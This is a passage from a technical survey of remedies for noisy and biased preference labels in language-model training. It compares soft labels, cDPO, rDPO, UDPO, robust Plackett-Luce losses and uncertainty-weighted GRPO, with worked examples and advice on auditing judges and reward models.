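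Related losses also use target probabilities for lists. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) weights responses by a softmax of their rewards and adds a term that restrains how far each response's likelihood rises. The targets in Sun and colleagues' multi-goal loss represent competing preferences and do not by themselves measure how noisy each score is.

In group-based reinforcement learning, expected ranks can replace hard ranks as rewards. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, in which a judge compares every pair of responses in both orders and each response's reward is its average score. If those scores are win probabilities, the reward is

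$$\frac{K - E[\text{rank}]}{K-1}.$$

The rewards for A, B, C and D would be 0.72, 0.67, 0.61 and almost 0. C's reward would be above the group average of 0.5, whereas its hard rank would give it 0.33. If D were absent, dividing by the group's standard deviation would still enlarge the small differences between A, B and C.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The quality of a soft label depends on how accurate its probability is. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists several ways to estimate this probability. A developer can query a judge repeatedly and average its verdicts, ask the judge to state a probability, read the probabilities of the words the judge uses to name a winner, or apply the Bradley-Terry formula to reward scores.

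These methods can give very different results. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared two of them on 490 pairs. Stated probabilities differed from the actual win rate by 12 percentage points on average across confidence groups, and word probabilities by 27. The paper's explanation is that a judge limited to answering "A" or "B" is very confident even when it is wrong. The GDPO experiments used word probabilities, and most of their labels on the original versions of three popular datasets were at least 0.95. Easy pairs could explain some of these high labels, but so could overconfidence.

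Even the stated probabilities could be misleading. When the judge gave the first response an average chance of 69%, that response won only 46% of the time. With cDPO, a label of 0.69 trains the model toward an implicit gap of 0.80 in favour of the first response, while the actual win rate implies a gap of 0.16 in favour of the second.

Reward scores cause the same problem if their scale does not match their noise. Skywork V1 scored one correct answer to the Wimbledon question 18 points above another. The plain Bradley-Terry formula turns that gap into odds of about 66 million to one, which is effectively a hard label. Using σ(ad), where d is the score gap and a is a slope fitted to human labels, corrects the scale on average but does not distinguish mistaken large gaps from correct ones.

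A reward model can also learn to predict its own uncertainty. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a distribution over scores for each response, and the win probability can be computed directly from these distributions. This lets the noise differ between responses, as in Thurstone's general law, but the predicted distributions need checking against human labels too.

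Position bias can make a judge's probabilities contradict each other. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that the chance of A beating B and the chance of B beating A may not add up to 1 when the judge sees the responses in different orders. If a judge gives A an 80% chance of winning when A comes first and a 30% chance when A comes second, the average is 55%. The GDPO researchers averaged their labels this way.

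Averaging over positions does not remove a judge's preference for longer responses. If the judge gives the longer of two equally good responses a 69.5% chance of being better, cDPO settles at a gap of 0.82 in favour of the longer one. Hard labels with the same bias would lead to the same gap over many pairs.

A calibration plot can miss such a bias. Suppose a judge reports a 70% probability that its preferred response is better in two equally sized groups of pairs. In one group it favours the longer response, which is better 55% of the time. In the other it favours the shorter response, which is better 85% of the time. The judge looks perfectly calibrated at 70%, yet its labels consistently overrate length. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) argues more generally that what matters is how a judge's errors correlate with features of the responses.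 It also warns that calibration on one set of pairs may not hold on the pairs a developer later selects for training.

Calibration therefore needs checking separately for pairs where the longer response has the higher probability and pairs where the shorter one does. The most confident labels need particular attention. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a judge's reversals on close pairs are expected noise that averages out, while errors on clear pairs tend to push a response's score consistently in one direction. A wrong label of 0.99 also trains the model toward a gap of 4.6 in the wrong direction, compared with 0.2 for a wrong label of 0.55.

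With enough human labels, a developer can fit a correction that maps the judge's outputs to human preferences. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does this for model leaderboards, using the corrected probabilities as soft targets in a Bradley-Terry fit. The same correction could supply training labels if the human labels cover the kinds of pairs in the training lists.

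## Losses that tolerate wrong rankings

Soft labels need an accurate probability for each pair. A developer who lacks one can instead change the loss so that a wrong order does less damage. Researchers developed most of these losses for pairs, assuming that every label has the same probability ε of being reversed.

### One flip rate for every pair

The original cDPO gives every pair the same soft label, 1 − ε, and therefore the same target gap. As before, d is the implicit gap, here measured in favour of the stored winner.

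Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that cDPO is biased, because its average over random flips differs from the DPO loss on the correct labels. Their own loss, rDPO, removes the bias:

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If flips really occur at rate ε, the term rDPO adds exactly cancels their average effect, but it also makes training noisier. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the trained model's shortfall that is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. At ε = 40% the first factor is 5, so matching the guarantee for clean data takes 25 times as many pairs. rDPO beat both DPO and cDPO on film-review and dialogue data with random flips added.

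However, rDPO is unbiased only when averaged over many label flips, and a dataset usually stores one label per pair. For that label, rDPO adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to DPO's gradient weight. This keeps the weight from reaching zero, so repeated passes keep widening the gap even if the label is wrong.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use a different correction, UDPO. Up to a constant, their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of seeing the stored label when a share ε of labels flip:

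$$L = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-d)\big].$$

The table shows each method's push toward the stored winner for ε = 20%.

| Current gap d | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

When the model strongly contradicts a label, UDPO mostly ignores the label, while rDPO pushes even harder than DPO.

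An earlier method, *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also limits the weight of labels that the model contradicts. DPO gives a pair with a gap of −2 about 7.4 times the weight of a pair with a gap of +2. ROPO lowers this ratio to 1.7 when its suppression parameter is 10. It then drops the pairs with the highest losses, trains again and repeats. Its win rate fell by no more than 4% when the researchers flipped 40% of the labels.

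Dropping high-loss pairs works for clear preferences but not for near-ties. Liang and colleagues calculate how close a DPO model must be to its final state before a flipped pair is sure to have a higher loss than a correct one. If people prefer the better response 60% of the time and 30% of labels are flipped, the model's predicted probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values. For A and B in the running example, where the better response wins 55.6% of the time, the limit is about 2 points.

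### Why near-ties need their own rate

In the four-response example, the flip probabilities are around 40% for the three near-ties and close to zero for the pairs that include D. Their average, 21.5%, is too low for the near-ties and too high for the pairs that include D.

If a developer gives cDPO this average, the target gap is 1.30 for every pair. With the actual flip probabilities, the target would be 0.23 for A and B and 6.1 for A and D. The single rate therefore trains the model to separate A and B too much and A and D too little.

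Using the correct flip rate for each pair fixes cDPO but causes a new problem for rDPO. At a flip rate of 44%, the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) is about 9, so at the start of training rDPO pushes A and B apart nine times as hard as DPO does. rDPO uses this factor to recover the loss for a perfectly labelled pair, in which A always beats B. With correct flip rates, rDPO therefore gives the most weight to the least informative labels.

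UDPO also assumes that the true preference is certain. Under that assumption, Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate ε does no harm, which is useful because developers rarely know the real rate. The proof does not cover near-ties. If A wins 55.6% of comparisons, no labels are flipped, and the developer sets ε to 20%, UDPO treats some of B's wins as flips and settles at a gap of 0.38 instead of 0.23. For any response that wins at least 80% of the time, the gap grows without limit.

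### Flip rates that depend on the pair

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the weight that would make training on flipped labels match training on clean ones. This weight depends on the strength of the preference as well as the noise rate, so the noise rate alone does not determine it. The paper estimates the strength from the trained model's implicit gap.

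In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the same formula as UDPO but predicts the flip rate ε with a logistic regression. The regression's inputs are the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. After a warm-up period, training alternates between updating the regression and updating the language model.

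FA-DPO treats near-ties sensibly if the predicted rates are right. At ε = 44%, its initial push on A and B is 0.06, compared with 0.50 for DPO. At 50% the push is zero, and above 50% the loss trains the model toward the opposite order.

The labels alone cannot determine those flip rates. If A wins 55.6% of the time, people may be almost indifferent, or A may be clearly better, with 44% of the labels flipped. FA-DPO's formula fits both explanations equally well, but the first implies a gap of 0.23 and the second implies an unlimited one. The choice between them depends on the regression's inputs and on what the language model learned during warm-up.

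*PLC-DPO* (2026) also estimates, during training, the probability that each pair's label is flipped. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, the average estimate was 47% for flipped pairs and 20% for unmodified pairs. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unmodified pair about 73% of the time. Some unmodified pairs must already have had doubtful labels, which would lower this figure. On clean data, the estimates tended to be higher where an independent reward model disagreed with the label.

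Lengthening the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 73.6 but barely changed how well the estimates separated the flipped pairs from the others. The gain therefore probably came from correcting labels later, when the model was better, rather than from finding more of the errors.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports simulations in which preference flips depended on the content of the responses. The method from *PLC-DPO* found nearly every flip, but only 30–37% of the pairs it flagged had been flipped. The paper's own weighting method wrongly flagged fewer pairs, and its detection rate approached 100% as the reversed preferences became clearer. Flips are thus easiest to detect when they reverse a clear preference and harder to detect in near-ties, where a reversed pair looks much like a correct one.

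Any of these estimates may fail to remove a consistent bias. In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) added pairs to UltraFeedback in which the much longer response was always the winner. The table shows results when these pairs made up 30% of the data. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of the model before preference training.

| Method | Win rate | Average length, in tokens |
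|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2% | 407 |
| cDPO | 33.5% | 366 |
| rDPO | 57.0% | 450 |
| Their method, CNRPO | 48.9% | 363 |

The rDPO model won most often but also wrote the longest answers, and the judge may have favoured length. CNRPO first learns the bias from a small dataset with many examples of it, then gives less weight to pairs whose label the bias alone would predict. This requires the developer to know which bias to look for.

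### A worst-case loss for whole rankings

Wu and colleagues extend the idea from pairs to lists without estimating flip rates. They treat the stored order τ as uncertain and train against the worst plausible alternative.

The ordinary Plackett-Luce loss gives τ a probability of 1. Wu and colleagues let an imaginary adversary choose any probability distribution over the K! orders within total variation distance ρ of the original. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Because the original puts all its probability on τ, this distance equals the probability that the adversary moves to other orders, so at least 1 − ρ must remain on τ.

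To raise the average loss as much as possible, the adversary moves the full ρ to the single order with the highest loss. The robust loss is then

$$L_{\text{rob}} = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{PL}}(\tau) + \rho\,\max_{\tau'} L_{\text{PL}}(\tau').$$

A list of eight has 40,320 possible orders, but finding the maximum doesn't require checking them all. The earlier formula for swapping neighbours shows that moving a response ahead of one with a higher implicit reward always increases the loss, because the higher-scoring response then stays in the pool for one more choice. Repeating such swaps leads to the order from lowest to highest implicit reward, which therefore gives the maximum loss. The software can find this order by sorting the model's current scores, then compute the loss a second time.

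The worst order is therefore always the reverse of the model's own ranking, regardless of the reward model's scores or which responses are nearly tied.

### The limit on the gap

With K = 2, the robust loss simplifies to

$$L_{\text{rob}} = -\log\sigma(d) + \rho\,\max(d, 0).$$

When the model disagrees with the stored order, this is the ordinary DPO loss. When the model agrees, the loss adds a penalty proportional to the gap, which makes it identical to cDPO with ε = ρ. It reaches its minimum at

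$$d = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho},$$

or 2.94 for ρ = 0.05. As with a soft label, training cannot keep widening the gap on a wrongly ordered pair. The limit is loose for a near-tie, since the flip probability of A and B justifies a gap of only 0.23.

For a stored list of four with ρ = 0.05, the loss is lowest when the gaps between neighbours are 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 from top to bottom. These gaps are the same whether the reward scores were 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 0.0 or evenly spaced.

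The penalty has a more useful effect when random errors average out over many similar pairs. If training could redraw the order of A and B many times, the ordinary loss would settle at a gap of 0.23 and the robust loss at 0.11. With ρ = 0.10, the gap would be almost exactly zero. In general, the robust loss ties two responses completely when their flip probability exceeds

$$1 - \frac{1}{2(1-\rho)},$$

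which is 47.4% for ρ = 0.05. Clear preferences survive but also shrink. The gap between A and D would settle at 2.9 instead of 6.1.

Setting ρ to the share of rankings that contain an error would be a mistake, because the adversary reverses the whole list. With a reliability of 0.8, at least 42% of four-response lists contain an error, but most of those errors are swaps between close neighbours, so a ρ of 0.42 would greatly exaggerate the noise. At K = 2, any ρ of 0.5 or more makes a gap of zero optimal, so the model learns no preference.

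### Tests on deliberately damaged rankings

Wu and colleagues trained on lists of four responses from UltraFeedback and damaged the training rankings. Near-tie damage swapped the two adjacent responses with the closest scores, and top-rank damage moved a lower-ranked response to first place. On new prompts, they measured Kendall's tau between each trained model's ranking and the undamaged ranking. The results below are for Qwen3-8B.

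| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie damage, 40% of lists | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-tie damage, all lists | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Top-rank damage, 40% of lists | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Top-rank damage, all lists | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

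Swapping the closest pair in every list did surprisingly little harm when training used the ordinary Plackett-Luce loss. Tau fell from 0.362 to 0.322, so the share of pairs in the right order fell from 68% to 66%. One likely reason the drop was so small is that the order of many swapped pairs was nearly arbitrary to begin with. The robust loss recovered only 0.005 of the 0.040 drop, and it lowered tau by 0.015 when no pairs were swapped.

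Promoting the wrong response in every list was far more harmful, and here the robust loss helped more, raising tau from 0.103 to a still poor 0.146. This fits the earlier result that moving a response several places changes the gradients more than swapping neighbours does.

Two other robust methods did worse than ordinary DPO in that last condition, with taus of −0.056 and −0.016. They protect against changes in the mix of training data by giving extra weight to pairs with high losses. When labels are wrong, those are often the pairs whose weight should be reduced most. Developers should therefore check what kind of change a "robust" loss is designed to resist.

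### How far to trust the differences

Wu and colleagues report no error bars or runs with different random seeds. Their results for the smaller model are consistent with a test set of 300 prompts. Tau for a single list of four typically has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an average over 300 lists has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Comparing two methods on the same prompts reduces the uncertainty, but probably not enough to make a difference of 0.005 meaningful.

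Variation between training runs adds to this. The 0.6-billion-parameter model with ρ = 0.10 and undamaged rankings appears twice in the paper, with a tau of 0.284 in the main results and 0.261 in a test of different values of ρ. This 0.023 difference between nominally identical settings is larger than most of the gains from the robust loss.

The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Across four models from the Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 families, the robust loss with ρ = 0.05 beat the ordinary loss in all 14 comparisons with damaged rankings and did worse in all four with undamaged ones. Its average gain was 0.014 for near-tie damage and 0.023 for top-rank damage, and its average deficit on undamaged rankings was 0.010. These comparisons share test prompts, so they are not fully independent, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

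The useful range of ρ is narrow. With ρ = 0.10, the robust loss won only five of the 14 comparisons. For the smallest Qwen3 model, with near-tie damage in 40% of lists, tau rose from 0.268 to 0.274 at ρ = 0.05, then fell to 0.226 at 0.30 and 0.103 at 0.50.

### Tests with a reward model in the loop

In the online experiments, the noise came from the reward model's mistakes. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained Qwen3-8B model's answer over the dataset's chosen answer.

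| List size K | ρ | GPT-4 prefers the model | Prefers the model or calls a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 25.0% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 27.7% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 23.8% | 45.9% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 24.2% | 46.1% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 28.9% | 48.0% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25.8% | 46.5% |

Without the correction, moving from two responses to four did not reliably help, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the correction makes longer lists more dependable. But the correction also helped at K = 2. With ρ = 0.05 at both lengths, four responses scored only 1.2 points higher than two, or 0.8 points lower if ties count. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 256 prompts, where 1.2 points is three prompts. The results therefore give some support to the correction, but little to the claim that it makes longer lists worthwhile.

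Increasing ρ from 0 to 0.05 at K = 4 gained about 13 prompts, which is suggestive but could be due to chance. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, ρ = 0.02 worked best, raising GPT-4's preference rate from 5.9% to 10.5% at K = 4 and from 7.8% to 10.2% at K = 2.

Wu and colleagues suggest adapting ρ to the data in future work. One way would be to use a larger ρ for lists with closely spaced scores, though the adversary would still reverse the clear pairs along with the close ones.

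### Weighting updates by uncertainty

In group-based reinforcement learning, which has no stored order for an adversary to change, a developer can instead shrink the advantages of responses with unreliable scores. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, UARM, in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward model predicts a range of plausible ratings for each response. They use held-out ratings to adjust the ranges so that about 90% contain the true rating, then convert the width of each range into a noise level $\eta_i$.

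UARM estimates the true variance ω² in a group by subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the scores. The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2+\eta_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\omega}.$$

The first factor is the reliability of that response's score. If every response has the same noise, the result is GRPO's advantage multiplied by √R. Pan and colleagues describe this case as standard GRPO, but the √R factor matters because it can differ between groups.

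UARM protects near-ties from noise, which GRPO does not. In a group with A, B, C and D and noise of 0.5, the advantages keep about 84% of their usual size under UARM. In a group with only A, B and C, the scores vary less than the noise estimate in about three quarters of cases. UARM then sets its estimate of the true variance to almost zero, and the advantages nearly vanish.

UARM only partly corrects the effect of one bad score. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a padded, repetitive answer scores 20 and a good, concise one scores 8, in a group with a mean of 9. GRPO gives them advantages of +1.66 and −0.15. A wide range for the padded answer would shrink its advantage toward zero. But UARM still subtracts the ordinary mean, which includes the score of 20, so the good answer's advantage stays negative.

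An auditor should also check how the width of the range is converted to a noise estimate. The published formula divides the full width by the normal quantile, which is 1.645 for 90% coverage. For normal errors, the standard deviation is half the width divided by that quantile, so the formula doubles the noise estimate and makes UARM shrink advantages more than it should.

The abstract reports less reward hacking (exploitation of the reward model's mistakes), but the experiments test only how well the reward model predicts ratings. On UltraFeedback, for the half of responses with the narrowest ranges, its predictions explained 79% of the variance in ratings, compared with 77% for the best competing method. Pan and colleagues leave tests of the reinforcement learning itself to future work and warn that the ranges may become unreliable as training moves the model's responses away from the calibration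 data.

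## Choosing a remedy and checking that it worked

The remedies differ in what a developer must know to use them, and each handles only some kinds of error. The last column of the table shows their effect on A and B in the running example, where A has a true quality of 2.0, B has 1.9, and the noise is η = 0.5. Under ordinary DPO, the stored winner gets an initial push of 0.50. If training could redraw the order many times, the gap in implicit reward would settle at 0.23.

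| Remedy | What it needs | Errors it handles | Main cost | Effect on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More scores per response | A judge whose scores vary between runs | Random flips | More judge calls | 16 scores each cut the flip probability from 44% to 29% |
| Dropping close pairs | A threshold, from η and R | Random flips, fully tied groups | Loses correct orders, concentrates bias | Dropped 84% of the time |
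| Margin equal to the score gap | Scores on a meaningful scale | Random flips, slightly | Strengthens confident errors | Initial push of 0.52 |
| Ties | A threshold and a matching tie parameter | Random flips, fully tied groups | Can erase small real differences | No push at equal rewards, pulled together otherwise |
| Soft labels or averaged rankings | Accurate probabilities | Random flips | Repeats the judge's bias | Target gap of 0.23 |
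| One flip rate for all pairs (cDPO) | The flip rate | Random flips that are equally common everywhere | Wrong rate for near-ties | Target gap of 1.30 |
| Robust Plackett-Luce loss | ρ | A wrong top response, in part | Slightly worse on correct rankings | Gap settles at 0.11 with ρ = 0.05 |
| Lambda loss with win-probability labels | Label values, not only ranks | Random flips | Keeps high weight on confident errors | 6% of the weight on A and D |
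| GRPO without division by the group's standard deviation | Nothing | Fully tied groups | Changes the size of updates | Without D, an advantage gap of 0.1 instead of 1.22 |
| Added ties that differ only in one trait | The trait to correct | Systematic bias | Edited copies of responses | Weakens any preference based on that trait |

Only the last remedy targets bias directly. Methods designed for random flips can still help when flips depend on an irrelevant feature, but less. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports that, in simulations, its weighting method reduced the error in the estimated preference by 40% relative to DPO when flips were random, and by 21% when they depended on such a feature.

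No remedy in the table handles a wrong top response well. Rescoring the top two or three responses in each list and ranking them by the new scores alone may work better, since noise probably inflated the original score of the response that ranked first.

### A decision path

The choice can follow from the noise measurements in this order:

1. Start with pairs that keep the same order across repeated scores and across an ensemble. If people reject those orders much more often when the longer response won, the main problem is bias. Correct the reward model or add trait ties first, because filtering, soft labels and the robust loss all leave the bias in place.
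2. If repeated scoring reverses many orders, average more scores before changing the loss.
3. Count the pairs below the threshold. If there are few, keep the ordinary loss.
4. If there are many and the accuracy curve fits well, use soft labels for a pairwise loss or averaged rankings for Plackett-Luce. If the probabilities are doubtful but data are plentiful, drop the close pairs. Record ties instead if the model must not separate close responses. If only ranks are available, try the robust loss with ρ near 0.05.
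5. For group-based reinforcement learning, compare the spread of scores in each group with η. If many groups have a spread no larger than the noise, stop dividing by the group's standard deviation.

### Counting the orders that survive

An audit can begin without any training. The auditor rescores a few hundred lists and counts how many of the stored orders stay the same, with separate counts for small and large score gaps. The count should use the same unit as the training data, such as pairs or full rankings. In the running example, a second scoring would reproduce about 75% of the pairwise orders, 35% of the pairs made from the best and worst responses, and 18% of the full rankings.

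In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a language model that scores several responses in one prompt changes its best-and-worst pair when the responses are reordered. With an unmodified 4-billion-parameter model, two random orderings gave different pairs 87.7% of the time. For a list of four, choosing the pair at random would change it 92% of the time. Averaging over ten orderings reduced the rate to 63.6%.

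A benchmark of ranking quality would not have revealed how unstable the best-and-worst pairs were. Two fine-tuned versions of the model scored 0.684 and 0.701 for the quality of their top-ranked response, but their pairs changed 86.9% and 66.1% of the time. The tie-breaking rule also matters. GPT-5.4 gave equal scores to nearly half of the candidate pairs, and its best-and-worst pair changed 48.9% of the time when the rule ignored input order and 85.1% when tied responses kept their input order.

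### Swapping close pairs on purpose

The next step can follow Wu and colleagues' near-tie test, which compares a model trained on the original rankings with one retrained after swapping the two neighbours with the closest scores in every list. Swapping A and B raises the share of wrong orders only from 44% to 56%, so a small drop in quality is expected and is not evidence that the loss resists errors. A third run, with the same number of swaps between clearly different responses, shows whether the test could have detected harm.

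The swap can also expose a bias. For example, if the longer response wins 69.5% of close pairs, it wins 30.5% after the swap. If the second model then writes noticeably shorter answers, training on the original close pairs was pushing the first model toward longer ones.

To test a remedy, the auditor repeats the original and swapped runs with the remedy in place and compares the drop in quality between them with the drop measured without the remedy. The final scores alone can mislead. Wang and colleagues' tests of UDPO also included Dr. DPO, another robust method. With 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO beat the starting model on 82.9% of summaries, compared with 56.1% for DPO. But Dr. DPO already led by 86.8% to 72.2% with no added flips, which accounts for more than half of its lead at 40%.

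The added errors should also differ from the ones the remedy assumes. For example, Xu and colleagues simulated flips that depended on features of the pair, but limited their method's flip predictor to length-based features because a real developer would not know what truly caused the flips.

Detecting small effects requires many prompts. If a model's true win rate against another is 52%, an evaluation needs about 4,900 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 500 prompts, the true win rate has to be about 56% for the same chance of detection. Each condition also needs several training runs, because two runs of the same condition can differ by more than the remedy's effect.

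### Comparing list sizes on an equal budget

A comparison between K = 2 and a larger K is fair only if both use the same amount of whichever resource is scarce. With 8,000 responses, a developer can cover 4,000 prompts at K = 2 or 1,000 at K = 8. Both options require 8,000 scores if the reward model scores responses one at a time, but a judge that compares every pair would make 4,000 comparisons at K = 2 and 28,000 at K = 8.

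Longer lists can help simply because they contain pairs that differ more in quality. If quality is normally distributed, the best and worst of eight responses differ by 2.85 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.13 for two random responses. A useful third run generates eight responses but trains only on the best and worst. If this run performs as well as training on the full ranking, the order of the middle responses added little.

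Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study how to choose pairs when human labels cost much more than responses. They generate a large pool of responses for each prompt and choose which pairs to label before collecting any preferences. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far the DPO-trained model falls short of the best one. Both bounds depend on the choice of pairs through the same matrix, which measures how much the comparisons reveal about the model's parameters. In tests on film reviews and assistant dialogue, their method made better use of the labels than common selection rules did. The theory assumes Bradley-Terry labels, so it covers random disagreement but not a judge's consistent bias.

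### Looking for a shared trait

The auditor should then check whether the winners of close pairs have something in common. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives five traits a program can measure: length in characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of the response's words that also appear in the prompt. For each trait, the auditor finds the share of close pairs in which the winner has more of it. With 1,000 pairs and five traits, a share above about 54% or below about 46% is unlikely to be due to chance.

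Such a share does not prove bias, since longer answers are sometimes more complete. The auditor should compare it with human labels on a sample of the same pairs. If people prefer the longer response 55% of the time and the reward model scores it higher 70% of the time, the difference needs correcting. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting one bias can push training toward another, so the auditor should check all the traits again after retraining.

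A separate check controls for length in the final evaluation. *reWordBench* (2025) compared two systems only on pairs of outputs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The system built on the more robust reward model still won 58%, 57% and 52% of comparisons in three settings. Each setting had only 100 to 250 such pairs, so the 52% result is compatible with no difference between the systems.

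### Using a judge that took no part in training

A model can learn the mistakes of the reward model that trained it, so the final comparison needs a different judge, preferably from another model family and trained on other data, along with some human ratings.

The online experiments by Wu and colleagues show that the choice of judge can change the conclusion. For Qwen3-8B with four responses per prompt, ρ = 0.10 gave the closest agreement with the training reward model's rankings (Kendall's tau of 0.265, versus 0.243 for ρ = 0.05). The ρ = 0.05 model did slightly better in GPT-4's evaluation, so an auditor who looked only at agreement with the reward model would have picked ρ = 0.10 instead.

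### Why reward-model accuracy is not enough

Comparing reward models by their accuracy on labelled pairs avoids the expense of retraining, but the most accurate one can still make training slow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that reinforcement learning that maximises the reward directly is slow if the reward model gives similar scores to all the responses the language model is likely to write. The paper's lower bound on training time grows as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance to one eighth doubles the bound. A reward model can have this problem even if it ranks every pair correctly, because the gaps between its scores can be tiny.

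The test used a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. One reward model ranked responses in the same order as ArmoRM but with smaller gaps between scores, so it was perfectly accurate. Training with it still raised the true reward much more slowly than training with reward models that ordered only 59% to 66% of the language model's own responses correctly. After one pass over the data, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

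These correlations cover only six reward models, one of them built to be accurate with low variance, so accuracy will not usually have a negative effect. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because the true reward can eventually fall when a model exploits an inaccurate reward model. The theorem doesn't apply to Plackett-Luce training, which would give identical results with ArmoRM's scores and the compressed ones.

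The result matters for remedies that shrink score differences in reinforcement learning. Grouping scores into levels or removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation can slow learning as well as reduce noise, so the auditor should compare models at several points in training.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a similar mismatch in creative writing. Judges that reasoned before choosing the better story agreed with a large reference judge more often, on a fixed set of stories, than judges that answered at once. But when both kinds supplied preferences for online DPO, the judges that answered at once produced the better writing model in seven of eight settings, as rated by the same reference judge.

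Raychev and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Reversing one label changes the update by the gradient of the implicit gap between the two responses, and this gradient differs from pair to pair. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore move the model by different amounts and in different directions. Errors that push the model in the same direction, such as those from a length bias, do more damage than errors that partly cancel. The judges can also differ in which pairs reach training, because the software discarded pairs whose verdicts cancelled out when the order of the responses changed.

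The study did not measure these gradients, so the explanation is untested. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained. When another judge from the same model family compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the answer-at-once training 42 times, which is too close to half to show a preference. In one setting, 94% of the stories from that training began with the same line despite their high ratings, so an auditor should read a sample of outputs as well as the scores.

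A fixed set of scores can produce better or worse training pairs, depending on the rule used to build them. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) used two rules to build 4,000 preference pairs from the same critic and the same pool of responses. The resulting models scored 0.758 and 0.596 on the same test. On a set of school mathematics problems where the two rules gave nearly the same training signal, the models performed almost equally.

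### Models that misrank their own training pairs

An auditor might also check whether the trained model ranks the training pairs correctly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reported that most preference-trained models of the time gave the preferred response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs. In the paper's own DPO runs, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked training pairs when validation loss was lowest.

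Much of this is due to the reference model. If it gives the worse response a log-probability 30 higher than the better one, then with β = 0.1 the implicit gap has to exceed 3 before the better response becomes more probable. At that point the pair's loss has fallen from 0.69 to below 0.05. For A and B, the justified gap of 0.23 shifts the log-ratio by only 2.3. A remedy that works will therefore leave many near-ties in the reference model's order.

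*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO's loss corresponds to a different accuracy, namely how often the trained model gives the preferred response a higher probability relative to the other than the reference model does. This means checking the order of the implicit rewards s. A model can do well on this measure while both responses become less probable, so it does not establish that the model writes better answers.

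A model can also learn a wrong order from data without any noise. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which a model with one adjustable parameter ranks three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO learns to prefer the first to the second, even though the second is the best and the correct data is unlimited. A large language model is far more flexible, but the example shows that the mix of comparisons can affect the learned order. Dropping close pairs changes that mix, which is another reason to retrain and test after filtering.

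Forcing the model to correct every pair it misranks does not seem to help. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave less weight to pairs that the model's implicit reward ordered wrongly. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way had a length-adjusted score of 54.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 48.2% for DPO. Giving those pairs more weight produced worse results than DPO. Wrong labels could explain this, but so could correctly labelled pairs that are too hard for the model.

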